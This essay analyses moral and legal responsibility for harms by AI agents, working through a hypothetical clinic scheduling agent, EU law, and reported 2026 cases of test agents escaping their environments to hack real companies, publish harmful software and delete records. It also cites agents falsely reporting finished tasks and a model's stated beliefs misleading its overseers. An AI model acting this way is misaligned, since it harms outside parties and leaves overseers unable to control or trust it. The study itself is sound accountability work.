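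People can also give answers that hide their responsibility. Danaher discusses an example from Rubel and colleagues, who accuse Facebook of "agency laundering", or using a machine to obscure one's own part in a harm. Facebook's automated system had helped advertisers place antisemitic advertisements. The company promised to change its practices but denied responsibility, pointing to the system's complexity. Yet Facebook had chosen to use the system, and it saved money by not paying people to check the advertisements. To answer for those decisions, it would have had to explain why it accepted the risk of such advertisements getting through.

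Kiener replies that answers help establish whether people met their obligations. In the second version of the clinic case, one question about warnings was enough to expose the manager. Without a duty to answer, the patient might have had no way to learn that the nurse had written to the manager.

An answer also affects what the hospital can say next time. Once the managers have explained that the agent cancels follow-ups when patients don't confirm, they can't claim that a second case was unforeseeable. If they apologise but don't change the target, the next patient's delay will be their fault, and the apology will be evidence against them. An empty apology is therefore risky, provided someone records it and checks it against what the hospital does.

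Questioners still need some power over people who lie or refuse to speak. A regulator could fine the hospital for a false or missing answer even if nobody was to blame for the original harm. The fine would punish the failure to answer, which is itself a fault, so it could be justified without claiming that people deserve punishment for accidents.

The harder problem is that blame discourages the honesty that answering requires. Toyota's workers hid their mistakes because managers punished those who admitted them. The manager who ignored the nurse would have had the same reason to lie. He may say nothing unless the hospital promises never to punish anyone. That promise may help the hospital learn more about what went wrong, but the patient may then see him keep his job.

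The hospital can avoid the worst of this by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes, but not anyone who conceals or ignores a warning. The clerk could then admit he missed a line in the log without risking his job, and the manager would gain nothing by waiting for the patient to ask.

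## What developers, deployers and overseers would owe

Duff and Kiener hold that people must answer for the harms they had to guard against. If they are right, the duties of each role begin long before the patient misses her appointment. These duties differ because the laboratory, the managers and the clerk know and control different things.

Baum and colleagues sort an agent's failures by who should have prevented them. The person in charge has to answer if she left something important out of the agent's instructions or never checked what it had done, and she can be blamed if she was careless. The company that supplied the system has to answer if the instructions were adequate but the system didn't follow them. The clinic's managers never mentioned follow-ups, so the failure seems to be theirs. If they had told the agent never to cancel a follow-up after a biopsy and it had done so anyway,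 the patient should ask the company why.

Few real cases would be this clear. Suppose the laboratory had told its customers that the model follows such rules 99 times out of 100. It would then have warned them that the model sometimes fails, and a hospital that relied on a written rule alone would have to explain that decision. Removing the agent's permission to cancel appointments would stop it from cancelling any, even when the model ignores the rule.

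### Developers

Only the laboratory's staff know what they tested, what went wrong in the tests and why they released the model anyway. They owe their customers this information in a form that customers can use. A warning that "the model may behave unexpectedly" is too general to be useful, since it is true of every model. Suppose testers gave the model 200 tasks with only a numerical target, and in six of them it met the target by deleting records. A hospital that knew this could have asked whether shortening a waiting list was a similar task. The laboratory could have reported the result without foreseeing that the model would cancel a cancer follow-up.

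Some faults appear only when an agent runs for days among real people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server and their own computers, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them and disclosed sensitive information. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when it hadn't. The study collected examples without measuring how often such failures happen, and the models date from early 2026, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely they are today. But laboratories can use it as a list of things to test for, and a laboratory that sold agents to hospitals without testing for them would have to explain why.

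After a harm, the laboratory owes an account of whether the behaviour had appeared in its tests and why it thought the release was reasonable. Baum and colleagues distinguish two ways such an account can succeed. A justification shows that the laboratory did nothing wrong, for instance that its tests were as thorough as anyone could reasonably ask. An excuse admits a fault but shows that blame would be unfair. For example, the laboratory might concede that it should have tested the model on appointment systems, but show that it could not have known customers were using the model on them.

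A laboratory that hid a bad test result or vouched for something it had never tested cannot rely on either reply. In one version of the clinic case, the managers asked about follow-ups and accepted a mistaken assurance. If the person who gave it had no evidence for it, she is to blame, though the managers who believed her are not.

### Deployers

The laboratory that developed the agent doesn't know the hospital's patients, so the hospital's managers owe reasons for using the agent there. An agent's good record with hotel bookings is weak evidence that it will work well in a cancer clinic, where a patient who hasn't confirmed an appointment may be too ill to answer the phone.

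They also owe a reason for each permission. One of the agents that Shapira and colleagues studied had no tool for deleting an email, so when it tried to protect a secret, it disabled its whole email program. Its permissions left out the small power it needed but included a much larger one. The clinic's agent may have been in a similar position. If it had been able to send reminders or ask a nurse to phone, it would have had an alternative to cancelling an unconfirmed appointment.

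Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss the harm. Baum and colleagues imagine an academic whose AI secretary turns down low-priority meetings. Each refusal looks sensible, but over some weeks the agent has cut a student off from supervision. The academic had never written down that students come first, and realizes she believes it only when she sees the pattern. The hospital could also have looked for a pattern, using a monthly count of cancelled follow-ups by department. The count would have taken an hour to read and might have shown a jump in oncology.

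Baum and colleagues conclude that people should put off using a high-risk agent until they can oversee it in this way, and suspect that they can't yet do so with current agents. That seems too strict where patients are already coming to harm on a waiting list, because the managers would also have to justify the delay. But managers rarely have to choose between a fully autonomous agent and none. They could let the agent cancel routine check-ups and only suggest other cancellations.

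After being harmed, the patient needs a named person at the hospital who will answer her questions. This person must be able to get reasons from the managers, the IT department and the laboratory, so it can't be the clerk. The named person need not be at fault or even have worked there at the time. The hospital might appoint someone whose real job is to calm people down, so if the named person can't explain the decision, the patient should be able to hear from whoever made it.

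The managers are blameworthy if they gave the agent powers it didn't need without considering the danger, if they heard about a dangerous cancellation and did nothing, or if they gave the clerk a job they knew nobody could do.

### Overseers

How much the clerk owes depends on what he could see, how long he had and whether he could stop the agent. Suppose the agent cancels 400 appointments a day and the clerk has an hour to read the log, which gives him nine seconds for each. The log shows the patient's name and the word "unconfirmed", but doesn't mention her biopsy. If he suspects a mistake, he can only email the IT department, which replies the next day.

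*Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) offers software engineers a method for finding mismatches between an AI system and its overseers' roles before anyone has to fill those roles. The engineers record how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see, then compare this with what authority each overseer has and how they take part. In one example, a paralegal at a law firm approves an AI system's changes to contracts. The system works largely alone and its suggestions are hard to trace to any legal rule, so the paralegal can check little more than whether they sound plausible.

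Mao and colleagues call this mismatch a responsibility gap, but whoever designed the paralegal's job can answer for it, so it isn't a gap in Matthias's sense. They propose that the system show its sources, its confidence and a short summary of its reasoning, and keep detailed logs that a senior lawyer audits. The paralegal must verify that every change has enough evidence before approving it.

In a trial with 24 people, 17 of them students, experts rated the requirements written with this method higher on average on six of seven measures. This is some evidence that the method improves the documents, but it doesn't show that overseers then catch more mistakes. The remedy could even make the clerk's position worse, because he would have more to read in the same nine seconds and a written duty to have read it. Buddeberg rightly adds that a human overseer needs to be free of time pressure, to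 understand the system, and to be able to weigh the moral and legal aspects of each decision.

An overseer also needs to see more than the agent's own reports. Agents have reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished, so the clerk should be able to look at the booking system itself.

In return, the clerk owes an honest effort and a warning if the job is impossible. Afterwards, he owes an account of what he saw and did. He is to blame if he noticed the biopsy and let the cancellation stand, or if he signed off logs that he had time to read but never opened. Doing this for months would also suggest that he cared little about the patients, but missing one line in nine seconds is almost no evidence about his character.

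### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then jammed open and water drained from the core. Backup pipes couldn't replace the water because someone had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They inferred it from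 another tank, which stayed full, and concluded there was too much water. So they switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish traces this coverage to press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. It later emerged that the clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks and that managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They also had workers cut corners when testing the valves and recording the tests, to save time and money.

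Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. They controlled the pumps, but their instruments misled them about what switching off the pumps would do. The managers who had tolerated the faulty pipe for weeks did not have that excuse. Their conduct is also better evidence of character than the operators' mistake. Anyone can misread a gauge once, but tolerating a known fault for weeks while cutting corners on tests suggests an organisation that put output ahead of safety. An investigator at the hospital could look for similar evidence by counting the warnings about the agent, finding out who received each one, and asking what happened to the people who sent them.

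The case supports a limit on blame. A person should be blamed only for as much of a harm as she could have controlled and foreseen, and her position as the last person who could have intervened doesn't show how much that was. Answerability requires less than blame does, so the clerk may owe the patient an account of what he did even if he had no real chance of saving her appointment.

Answering can also protect the overseer. "I had nine seconds for each entry, and the log didn't show biopsies" is a complete answer, and it leads to questions for the person who designed the log. If nobody questions the overseer, his superiors may blame him before he has given his own account. At Three Mile Island, for example, the plant's managers helped supply the first public account of the accident.

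One objection is that overseers accept their jobs. A doctor who signs a statement that she has reviewed every cancellation, knowing that she hasn't, can't excuse herself by saying there were too many to review. She controlled whether she signed, so she is to blame for the false assurance and for any harm she should have expected when others relied on it. A clerk who has to watch the log or lose his job has much less choice.

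Not blaming the clerk also doesn't prove that a manager is guilty, because if everyone took reasonable care, no one is to blame. But a manager is at fault if she assigned a person to review the log so that there would be someone to blame. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which an organisation produces records of human control without exercising that control.

### Outside evaluators

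Some overseers work for neither the laboratory nor the hospital. A laboratory may let an outside organisation test its models and publish the results, on terms they both agree to. Those terms determine what the evaluators can see and what the laboratory can remove from their reports.

The questions for the clerk also apply to these evaluators. They may see far more than he can and have longer to look, but those who work by agreement with the laboratory usually can't stop a release. They therefore owe the public an honest report. They are to blame if they hide or soften a finding to keep their access, but not for a release they criticised and couldn't prevent.

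Redactions make evaluators' reports harder to check. Suppose evaluators find examples that make them doubt a laboratory's monitoring, and the laboratory removes those examples as confidential. Readers would then see only the reassuring evidence. Redactions do the most damage when readers don't know that the removed material would have changed the conclusion, so evaluators should at least be free to say when it would.

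### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, which calls a system's developer the "provider", turns some of these duties into law. As Baum and colleagues explain, the Act divides the oversight of high-risk systems between provider and deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, monitor it, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover what the clerk could see and whether he could stop the agent, but they don't set a minimum time for his review.

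They also don't bind the hospital yet. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 but left the requirements for risk management and human oversight unchanged. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), says the whole Act will apply in 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments mostly just provided more time.

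Even in 2028 the scheduling agent may fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public healthcare but doesn't mention ordinary appointment booking. However, since August 2025, companies that provide general-purpose models have already had to document them and explain their capabilities and limits to businesses that build on them. This duty is close to what the laboratory owes the hospital, though it gives the patient nothing directly.

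Her best route to an explanation is probably the EU's older data protection regulation. If a machine alone makes a decision that significantly affects someone, that person can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about a phone company that had refused a woman a contract, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this information must explain the procedure and principles the system actually applied to her data. A hospital might try to avoid the rule by having the clerk approve each cancellation, but a token approval shouldn't count as a human decision.

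Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. A person seriously affected by a decision can ask the deployer what role a high-risk system played in it and what the main elements of the decision were. This comes closer to asking the managers for their reasons, but it applies only if the agent counts as high-risk. Both rights concern the decision about the patient, and neither clearly lets her ask why the managers chose a bare target.

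Under Article 25, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues also point out that nobody yet knows whether writing detailed rules for an agent could count as such a modification. If it did, a hospital that carefully told its agent which appointments to protect could end up with more legal duties than one that gave it only a target.

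### Paying for the harm

Liability is separate from all of this. An insurer could send the patient a cheque within a week even if nobody was at fault and nobody had told her anything. A settlement might also require her to keep quiet. A manager who ignored the nurse's warning would still deserve blame if, by luck, no patient was harmed and no compensation was owed.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by their defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The patient would have to show that the agent was defective and that the defect injured her. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses, so the risk of having to pay gives the company a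 reason to provide something like an answer.

But a manufacturer can usually escape liability under the directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. So the patient could go uncompensated in the kind of unforeseeable case that worried Matthias. The directive also mostly doesn't cover the hospital, because it didn't make the agent. Her claim against the hospital would depend on national law, which usually requires negligence, though an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence as well as its own. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but later withdrew it.

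A German court has shown how a company can be liable for an AI system's output without being at fault. In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), considered the AI summaries that appear above Google's search results. The summaries had mixed up two publishing companies with other businesses and linked them to subscription scams. None of the web pages cited in the summaries made that connection.

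The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't deal with complaints sent to that address and referred the lawyers to an online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar summary, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. It would have helped the publishers to have a named person who was required to answer them.

Search engines in Germany normally have to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because they merely point to what other people have written. LG München I held that the AI summaries were Google's own statements, and that Google was responsible for them because it had introduced the system and only it could influence the algorithms. The rule the court applied doesn't require fault. Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links, but the court replied that users'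 ability to check a false statement doesn't excuse whoever made it.

The court also gave an argument that resembles the one for a responsibility gap. The owners of the cited web pages hadn't made the false statements, so the publishers couldn't take action against them. If Google had to respond only to obvious violations, the publishers might have had nobody to take action against. The court treated this as a reason to hold Google liable. Courts and lawmakers can close a gap in liability by deciding who must act or pay, but this doesn't close a gap in blame, because a ruling doesn't make anyone blameworthy who wasn't already.

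The judgment temporarily bars Google from repeating most of the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It awards no damages and doesn't require Google to explain what went wrong. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

German courts disagree about whether AI summaries count as the search company's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the ruling as part of a trend, along with decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the question in the Hamm case. But Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes a Berlin decision of 1 June in a dispute about trademarks and unfair competition. The Berlin court refused to treat AI summaries as the company's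 own statements, because users understand that the summaries draw on other people's websites.

The Munich reasoning is about false statements, so it would help the clinic's patient only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close, though, because the hospital introduced the agent and decided what it could do, and no outsider cancelled her appointment.

### Duties by role and kind

In this table, "law" marks a legal rule, "practice" marks something organisations already do without a general legal duty, and "argued" marks a conclusion that rests only on moral argument. The legal entries are for the EU.

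| | Attributability | Answerability | Accountability | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | **Argued:** repeated releases despite testers' warnings reflect on the laboratory's character. | **Law:** document general-purpose models and tell businesses that build on them about their limits. **Argued:** give people harmed the reasons for release. | **Argued:** blame for hiding a known fault or giving an assurance without evidence. | **Law:** pay for injuries from defective products without proof of fault, for products marketed after 9 December 2026. |
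| **Deployer** | **Argued:** repeated neglect of warnings reflects on the organisation's character. | **Law:** explain significant decisions that a machine makes alone. **Law, not yet fully in force:** explain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. **Argued:** justify each permission and name a person who will answer. | **Argued:** blame for needless powers, ignored warnings or an impossible oversight job. | **Law:** pay under national rules, usually for negligence. **Law, disputed between courts:** stop false statements by one's own AI system, even without fault. |
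| **Overseer inside the organisation** | **Argued:** months of signing unread logs, with time to read them, reflect on the overseer's character. | **Argued:** warn if the job is impossible, and say afterwards what one saw and did. | **Argued:** blame only for what one could see, had time to consider and could stop. | **Law:** the employer generally pays for an employee's negligence. |
| **Outside evaluator** | **Argued:** a habit of softening reports to keep access reflects on the evaluator's character. | **Practice:** publish findings on terms agreed with the laboratory. **Argued:** say when a redaction would change the conclusion. | **Argued:** blame for hiding a finding, but not for a release one couldn't stop. | **Law:** depends on contracts and national rules. |

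## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

In the summer of 2026, three AI laboratories admitted that agents they were testing had broken into the computer systems of real organisations. The laboratories were measuring how well their models could hack, so they had switched off some of the usual safeguards and told the agents to break into practice targets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the real organisations.

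### What the agents did

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its agents got out of their test environment in early July. About 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers and took login details and a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face caught the intruder without knowing whose it was. It announced the intrusion on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and said it had found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. Its staff linked the alert to Hugging Face the next day, and OpenAI announced its agents' involvement on 21 July.

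The announcement led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In one, agents reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, an agent published harmful software that 15 real systems installed within about an hour, then used a security company's login details to get further into that company's systems. In the third, an agent broke into a company's application but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic had told the agents that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, meant that they did, so they had not needed to escape. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026,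 and reported that agents in the database case had also deleted records.

On 5 August Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company after Irregular mistakenly gave the model internet access, The News reported. Mann had reported the hack first, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, citing an unnamed source who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. Irregular said the fault was the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed, according to Shepparton News.

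### Who gave reasons, and for what

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public about the intrusion within two days of its own alert, but took longer to explain it. On 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions and said the company was still investigating, Fortune (2026) reported. The following week Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement, according to Fortune. OpenAI published its full technical report on 26 August, the same day as a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that had examined the models' behaviour. Five weeks is a reasonable time to reconstruct an intrusion this complicated, so the delay alone is weak grounds for criticism.

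OpenAI's published accounts explain the failure in detail but justify only some of the decisions behind it. In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that it had switched off the filters that stop a model from hacking because it wanted to measure the most the models could do. That is a good reason to remove anything that would block the model, but OpenAI also ran these tests without monitors that only read what the model is doing, and the same reason doesn't justify leaving those out.

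OpenAI explained the missing monitors in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had concentrated its monitoring on major training runs and on agents its own staff used, because it considered those the riskiest. This is an answer in Shoemaker's sense, since it gives OpenAI's reason for monitoring one kind of work rather than another. It also reveals a poor judgment, because a model with reduced safeguards and instructions to hack seems an obvious thing to monitor.

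On 5 July, OpenAI's security team opened an investigation after agents had overloaded an internal system. The team made repairs, and the tests resumed within days. Another team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet in late May, but according to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July problem did not know how significant this was. Their ignorance explains why they thought it was safe to resume the tests, but it does not justify the decision, because it leaves open whether they should have asked more questions first. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it had handled the warning signs.

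Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. The two that it reached first had noticed nothing and might never have known to ask questions without Anthropic's message. Anthropic said it runs the tests because it needs to know what a model can do before deciding which safeguards to release it with, and that outside partners build more varied tests than it could alone. It gave little explanation of why nobody had checked the internet connection, beyond the misunderstanding with Irregular and the remark that a test containing only fictional targets "may appear to be low-risk".

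Anthropic added that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Like Kiener's volunteer, it invited questions without admitting that it deserved blame. This helps victims who don't know whether to approach Anthropic or Irregular, but Irregular still owes an answer for its own part.

Part of Anthropic's first explanation was wrong. In July it said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the agents had written that they believed the real systems were part of a simulation. It then tested that explanation by restarting the agents at various points in the record with altered evidence. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the harmful software, behaved much the same when the evidence made a simulation less plausible and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so its stated reason was a poor predictor of its behaviour.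 Claude Opus 4.7, the model in the database case, had written that the real company was a permitted target. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so its stated reason was a somewhat better predictor.

Anthropic concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. The mistake had made its models look better, so Anthropic's correction gives people some reason to trust its other answers.

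In a statement on 5 August, Meta attributed the incident to a configuration error. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) responded with a letter questioning, among other things, how Meta decides to authorise tests with reduced safeguards. This was a request for Meta to justify its decisions, and a configuration error cannot justify them.

### Whether anyone is to blame

Blame requires foresight only of the general kind of harm. Nobody could have predicted that OpenAI's agents would choose Hugging Face, but it was easy to foresee that an agent instructed to hack might hack the wrong target.

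OpenAI took the serious precaution of testing the closed environment, and the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI would have a fairly good excuse if its staff had not seen agents reach the internet in May and had another reason to look closely after the July overload. The tasks also added to the danger, because a persistent agent with an impossible task is likely to look for a way around it. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their unauthorised messages.

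OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This counts less against OpenAI because it improved the system with hindsight, and the version it had in early July might have missed the signs. Still, the finding shows that the agents' written reasoning contained warning signs.

The public record therefore supports the judgment that OpenAI, as an organisation, was careless. The company comes close to agreeing, since it says some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. The record doesn't yet support blaming a particular person. Someone at OpenAI may have read the May warning and put off acting on it, as the clinic's manager did with the nurse's warning, in which case that person is to blame. Or the warning may never have reached anyone who could act on it, in which case several people may each be slightly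 at fault for a bad reporting system, as on the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

Anthropic has a weaker excuse for its test environment, because checking whether a machine can reach the internet is much easier than finding an unknown flaw in software. Anthropic concedes that careful checks, live monitoring or a more thorough reading of the records could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. Its best defence is that it relied on a specialist partner. People reasonably rely on specialists, but they usually still check the few things that would be disastrous to get wrong.

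Anthropic was also slow to discover what had happened. Its records contained evidence of a January break-in, which it didn't find until August. Because Anthropic hadn't noticed it, the January break-in doesn't show that the company knowingly took the same risk again in April. Its staff couldn't be expected to read 141,006 records by hand, but once the company had a reason to look, it found the first three incidents in two days with the help of AI. It could have run a similar search earlier.

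Meta's responsibility depends partly on when its test took place. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. If Irregular then ran Meta's test with the same fault, the mistake would be very hard to excuse. If the test came earlier, Meta's case resulted from the same error while it was still undiscovered, and the main question for Meta is why it too had not checked.

On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of its tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute had given the model internet access on purpose, so a misconfiguration can't explain this case. The institute therefore has to justify the access itself, for example by showing that the test needed it and that someone could have stopped the agent in time.

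Since these disclosures, no laboratory can plausibly call a break-in during testing unforeseeable, but other kinds of harm may still come as a surprise. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Anthropic disclosed in October that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. A laboratory that had learned only to guard against hacking would have missed this. The more useful lesson from July was that agents under test may affect people outside the laboratory, which would have been a reason to restrict messages to outsiders as well. How much blame Anthropic deserves for the false tip depends on whether it could have learned this lesson before the test.

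### What the responses show about priorities

If an organisation can have a character, the sacrifices it makes are better evidence of that character than its statements. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successes) on the newest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now monitors all tests in which its stronger models use tools, and estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. Staff have 30 minutes to show that a severe alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

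Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models, and for several weeks it also paused the riskier parts of their training. It built a system that blocks an agent's attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. It asked outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is closed and the task is solvable, and to tell the agent which targets are off limits.

These measures cost money and took time, but they followed public embarrassment. A laboratory that cared only about its reputation would also have had reason to take them, especially before a stock market listing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that both companies were heading for one. The pauses show that the laboratories will give up some speed under pressure, but they are weak evidence about what the laboratories would do without it.

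The companies' actions before July are more informative. In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month to repair faulty ones. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. If its account is accurate, it accepted these delays months before anyone outside knew of a break-in. Yet Anthropic admits that the security work overlooked tests, "above all" those run by outside partners. OpenAI had built monitors, but they did not cover these tests either.

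This may mean that both companies protected their own models and data first and considered outsiders later, or that they assumed a closed test was safe. The published facts fit both explanations equally well, so it is too early to conclude that the companies were indifferent. Internal messages discussing the risk to outsiders could support either explanation. Another break-in through the same weakness would make the first more plausible.

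Some of the disclosures are better evidence of candour than others. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had missed, and it might have avoided discovery by saying nothing. OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, so staying silent would have been very risky. Meta confirmed its incident only after a journalist had the story. OpenAI and Meta might have disclosed everything anyway, but we can't tell from the order of events.

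Anthropic's public argument in mid-August also made the company look less cautious than it was. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models. Two weeks later, the company revealed that it had paused some training (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The two statements are compatible, because the pause covered only the riskier training environments.

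### Lawsuits and the limits of negligence

The Trump administration would rather rely on lawsuits than new rules to keep AI companies careful. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stanciuc. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, also prefers existing liability law.

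The main American hacking statute may not cover these cases, because it requires intent and nobody at the laboratories seems to have intended an attack. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that agents could do things that would be crimes for a human and "no one could be liable under current law", though his warning is about liability rather than blame.

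A victim could instead sue for negligence, which doesn't require intent. She would have to show that the laboratory failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her loss. The objection is that reasonable care may not make an agent safe. Suppose a laboratory takes every sensible precaution and one test in 100,000 still ends in a break-in. The victim of that test gets nothing, because nobody was careless. Courts also tend to ask how carefully a company ran a test, not whether it should have run so many. The laboratory would keep the benefits of large-scale testing and leave strangers to pay for the remaining accidents.

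Strict liability would make the laboratory pay for those accidents too, which would give it a reason to run fewer dangerous tests or find safer ones. Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill takes this approach and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, since it would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

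Laboratories test models partly to protect the public, and strict liability could make those tests more expensive. A laboratory might then run fewer of them and release a model that it understands less well. The law could reduce this danger by making the laboratory equally liable for harm the model does after release, so that skipping the tests would save it nothing.

The objection to negligence is sound, but the 2026 break-ins don't illustrate it well. OpenAI left its tests unmonitored after earlier warnings, and Anthropic didn't check an internet connection. A court could find both careless by ordinary standards. The objection will matter more once laboratories take all the precautions they now say they should have taken and an agent still escapes.

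A more immediate weakness of lawsuits is that victims can't sue over a break-in they don't know about. Two of the organisations that Anthropic's agents attacked learned of it only from Anthropic. A laboratory that expects to pay for every incident it reports has a reason not to search its records. The White House seems to have recognised part of the problem. On 9 October its new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". That demand probably won't work without a penalty for failing to report, which would be a new rule.

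### The European Commission's inquiries

In October the European Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models.

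Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that formal investigations could open that month or slip to January. On 6 December, The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson who said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act. The reports don't mention a plan to investigate Meta, although Irregular said that Meta's incident had the same cause as Anthropic's.

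Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the break-ins happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A research exemption makes most sense when the research affects nobody outside the laboratory, but these tests did affect people outside it. That is a good argument for writing the law to cover them, but it doesn't settle whether the present text does.

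Opening an investigation would not establish that either company was at fault, but the investigation could uncover facts on which the moral judgments depend: what happened to the warning from May, who approved restarting OpenAI's tests in July, and whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had the job of checking the connection. METR may answer the last of these sooner, since Anthropic has agreed to let it question employees, who may share confidential information.
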